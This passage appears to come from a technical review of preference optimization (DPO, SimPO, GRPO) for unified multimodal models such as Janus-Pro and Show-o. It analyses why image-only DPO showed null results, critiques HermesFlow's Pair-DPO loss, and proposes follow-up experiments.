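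The sum of the token terms can also capture properties of the whole image, because each term depends on all the earlier tokens and the sum is the image's exact log-probability. For example, suppose an image has two tokens, each red or blue, and people prefer images in which the two match. The reference model gives red and blue a probability of 0.5 at both positions. The policy can keep the first token's probabilities unchanged and learn to repeat its color with a probability of 0.9. The log-ratio is then +0.588 for every matching image and −1.609 for every mismatched one, so the policy has learned the preference even though neither color is better by itself. Text works the same way, since the labels on the answer pairs also applied to whole answers.

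The gradient measurements suggest another explanation. Rao and Rachuri describe each image pair as contributing a negligible signal, but the image gradients were larger than the answer gradients. They barely reinforced one another because gradients from different image pairs were nearly orthogonal, with an average cosine of 0.006. If all gradients have the same length, only 0.6% of the squared length of a single-pair gradient lies in a direction common to all pairs. Averaging 128 pairs per step would raise that share to about 45%. For answers, where the cosine was 0.04, a single pair already gives 4%. A batch size of 1 therefore hurts the image task much more, although Adam's momentum reduces the problem somewhat by averaging over recent steps.

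The smaller model's result is also hard to reconcile with the idea that tokens obscure the preference. Image-only DPO lowered that model's CLIPScore by 0.97, the largest change in that column, so training clearly affected its images, though for the worse.

### Comparison with runs that worked

Tong and colleagues used the same model family, the same kind of token and ordinary DPO, and obtained large gains on T2I-CompBench. Discrete tokens therefore cannot be a general barrier. Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) provide a second counterexample in *Reinforcing Multimodal Understanding and Generation with Dual Self-rewards*. They trained Janus-Pro-7B with SimPO, sampling new outputs during training, and scored each generated image by the probability the model assigned to the original prompt given that image.

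The columns below compare the null result with these two experiments. The figures for DPO with gains are for the HPS reward model.

| | DPO without gains | DPO with gains | SimPO with gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image data | 288 pairs, or 153 in a second test | 5,600 pairs | 5,600 prompts, five passes |
| Chosen and rejected | photograph and generated image, or two generated images | best and worst of 4 generated images | best and worst of 8 generated images |
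| Source of the labels | CLIP | HPS | the model itself |
| Learning rate | $10^{-6}$ | not reported | $3 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| Batch size | 1 | not reported | 128 |
| CLIPScore | 26.9 → 26.7 | – | – |
| T2I-CompBench, color | – | 63.3 → 85.3 | 64.3 → 77.7 |
| GenEval | – | 78.0 → 77.3 | 79 → 84 |

The number of preference pairs is the most obvious difference. Rao and Rachuri found the same null result with 150, 153 and 288 pairs, but this range is too narrow to show what happens with several thousand.

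To test whether the photographs were the problem, Rao and Rachuri replaced them with on-policy pairs, sampling two images per caption at different temperatures and using CLIP to pick the better one. With the resulting 153 pairs, CLIPScore changed by −0.16, about the same as with photographs. This makes it less likely that the photographs were the cause, but the test did not vary the batch size or the learning rate.

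Their learning rate of $10^{-6}$ was low for LoRA. *Mitigating Task Objective Conflicts for Continual Learning in Unified Multimodal Models* (2025) fine-tuned the same model in two stages, including one with LoRA, at rates of $10^{-4}$ and $2 \times 10^{-5}$ with 32 examples per batch. That was supervised training, which usually tolerates larger steps. The answer-only run learned well at $10^{-6}$, and Zheng and colleagues improved Janus-Pro with GRPO at the same rate and a batch size of 16, so the rate is not too low in itself. The combination of small steps, single-pair batches and conflicting gradients is a more plausible cause than any one setting.

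The tests differed too. With 200 captions, the CLIPScore difference from the starting model has a standard error of about 0.3, so the test could miss useful gains. *HermesFlow* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) raised Show-o's GenEval score from 0.53 to 0.69 but its CLIPScore by only 0.45. An insensitive test still doesn't explain why the training loss never fell. The HPS run by Tong and colleagues, a positive result, would also look like a failure if judged by GenEval alone.

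A small first experiment would be to train on ten image pairs until the loss either falls or has clearly stalled. If visual tokens obscured the preference, the model could not fit even those ten pairs. The decisive experiment would then swap the data and the settings between the two DPO studies. If the loss also stays at ln 2 on the 5,600 pairs with a batch size of 1 and a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, the settings are the cause. If the 288 pairs produce a low training loss under settings that work, but no improvement on held-out pairs, the problem is too little data. Both runs should report T2I-CompBench and CLIPScore so that the conclusion does not depend on the choice of metric.

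### HermesFlow and pairs from the same inputs

Yang and colleagues trained Show-o, with 1.3 billion parameters, on both tasks at once. They started from 5,000 images with captions and used each image and its caption to build two preference pairs:

1. The model writes several captions for the image. The caption most similar to the original becomes the chosen output, and the least similar one becomes the rejected output.
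2. The model generates several images from the original caption and answers questions about each of them. The image with the most correct answers becomes the chosen output and the one with the fewest becomes the rejected output, provided that the best image scores above 60%.

After each round, the trained model produces new candidates. If the best new candidate beats the previous chosen output, it becomes the new chosen output and the previous one becomes the rejected output. Otherwise, the best new candidate is paired with the previous rejected output, which gives an easier comparison. Training used β = 0.2, a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-5}$, a batch size of 4 for each task and 3,000 steps.

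The loss printed in the paper, called Pair-DPO, multiplies the two margins inside one sigmoid:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{Pair}} = -\log \sigma\big(\Delta_{\mathrm{answers}} \cdot \Delta_{\mathrm{images}}\big)$$

This loss cannot be right as written. Margins of −2 and −2 have a product of 4 and a loss of 0.018, the same as margins of +2 and +2, so a model could lower the loss by ranking both pairs wrongly. At the start of training both margins are zero, and the gradient with respect to each is proportional to the other, so the model would receive no gradient. The paper's appendix starts with the ordinary sum of two DPO losses, then turns it into the product by an invalid step. Since the model did learn, the training probably used the sum.

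| Show-o | POPE | MMMU | GenEval | DPG-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80.0 | 27.4 | 0.53 | 67.5 |
| DPO on captions only | 80.8 | 27.8 | 0.58 | 67.9 |
| DPO on images only | 80.5 | 27.5 | 0.70 | 70.0 |
| Both, one round | 81.1 | 28.0 | 0.68 | 70.2 |
| Both, two rounds | 81.3 | 28.1 | 0.69 | 70.2 |
| Both, three rounds | 81.4 | 28.3 | 0.69 | 70.2 |

MMMU consists of college-level questions about images and diagrams. Training on both tasks kept almost all of the image gains and slightly improved understanding. Nearly all the improvement came in the first round. Yang and colleagues say that one round of joint training beats DPO on either task alone, but image-only DPO scored higher on GenEval, and scores on the understanding benchmarks differed by less than one point. The results show that joint training did no harm here, but they are only weak evidence that the tasks help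 each other.

With too few candidates per input, captioning and image generation both fell below their starting levels, and image generation needed more candidates than captioning to recover. When 35 people compared the trained model's images with Show-o's, 58% of their votes favored the trained model's.

### Joint training on Janus-Pro with other losses

Hong and colleagues ran the same kind of comparison on Janus-Pro-7B. For understanding, the model described 5,600 images, and each description's score was the probability the model gave to the original image given that description. The first three columns are from T2I-CompBench. LLaVA-Bench tests open-ended answers about images.

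| Janus-Pro-7B | Color | Shape | Texture | HallusionBench | LLaVA-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 64.3 | 34.9 | 48.5 | 37.0 | 74.0 |
| Answers only | 53.1 | 33.6 | 41.4 | 38.9 | 81.4 |
| Images only | 78.2 | 57.9 | 72.7 | 37.3 | 77.3 |
| Both | 77.7 | 57.6 | 72.9 | 38.9 | 81.5 |

Here joint training matched the better single-task run on almost every measure. One likely reason is that SimPO divides each log-probability by the number of tokens, so a 576-token image no longer outweighs a short description just because it is longer. This division does part of what the weight of 0.92 was meant to do.

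In the answers-only row, training lowered the color score by 11 points. This contradicts Rao and Rachuri, who call answer-only DPO safe for image generation because CLIPScore fell by just 0.05. DPO may do less damage than this experiment suggests, because the run was longer and used SimPO, which has no reference model to limit how far the policy moves. Still, anyone training only on answers should test the model's images, preferably with a benchmark that checks attributes.

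Zheng and colleagues used GRPO instead, on about 16,000 examples, each matching a question about an image with a prompt to generate the same or a similar image. The reward was accuracy for answers and HPS for images. Janus-Pro-7B improved on both tasks, from 41.1 to 47.0 on MMMU and from 0.79 to 0.85 on GenEval. With the 1-billion-parameter model, they also measured the cosine similarity between the two tasks' gradients. The median was 0.12 for matched examples and 0.06 for random ones, so the gradients did not conflict on balance even for random examples.

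They credit the gains to the matching, but the choice of examples mattered as much in their tests. With the full method, the smaller model scored 40.4 on MMMU and 0.79 on GenEval. The scores fell to 38.4 and 0.73 when the matches were random, and fell to the same values when random examples replaced the typical ones that the method selects by clustering the images. A team trying to reproduce the result should therefore spend as much effort on choosing the examples as on matching them.
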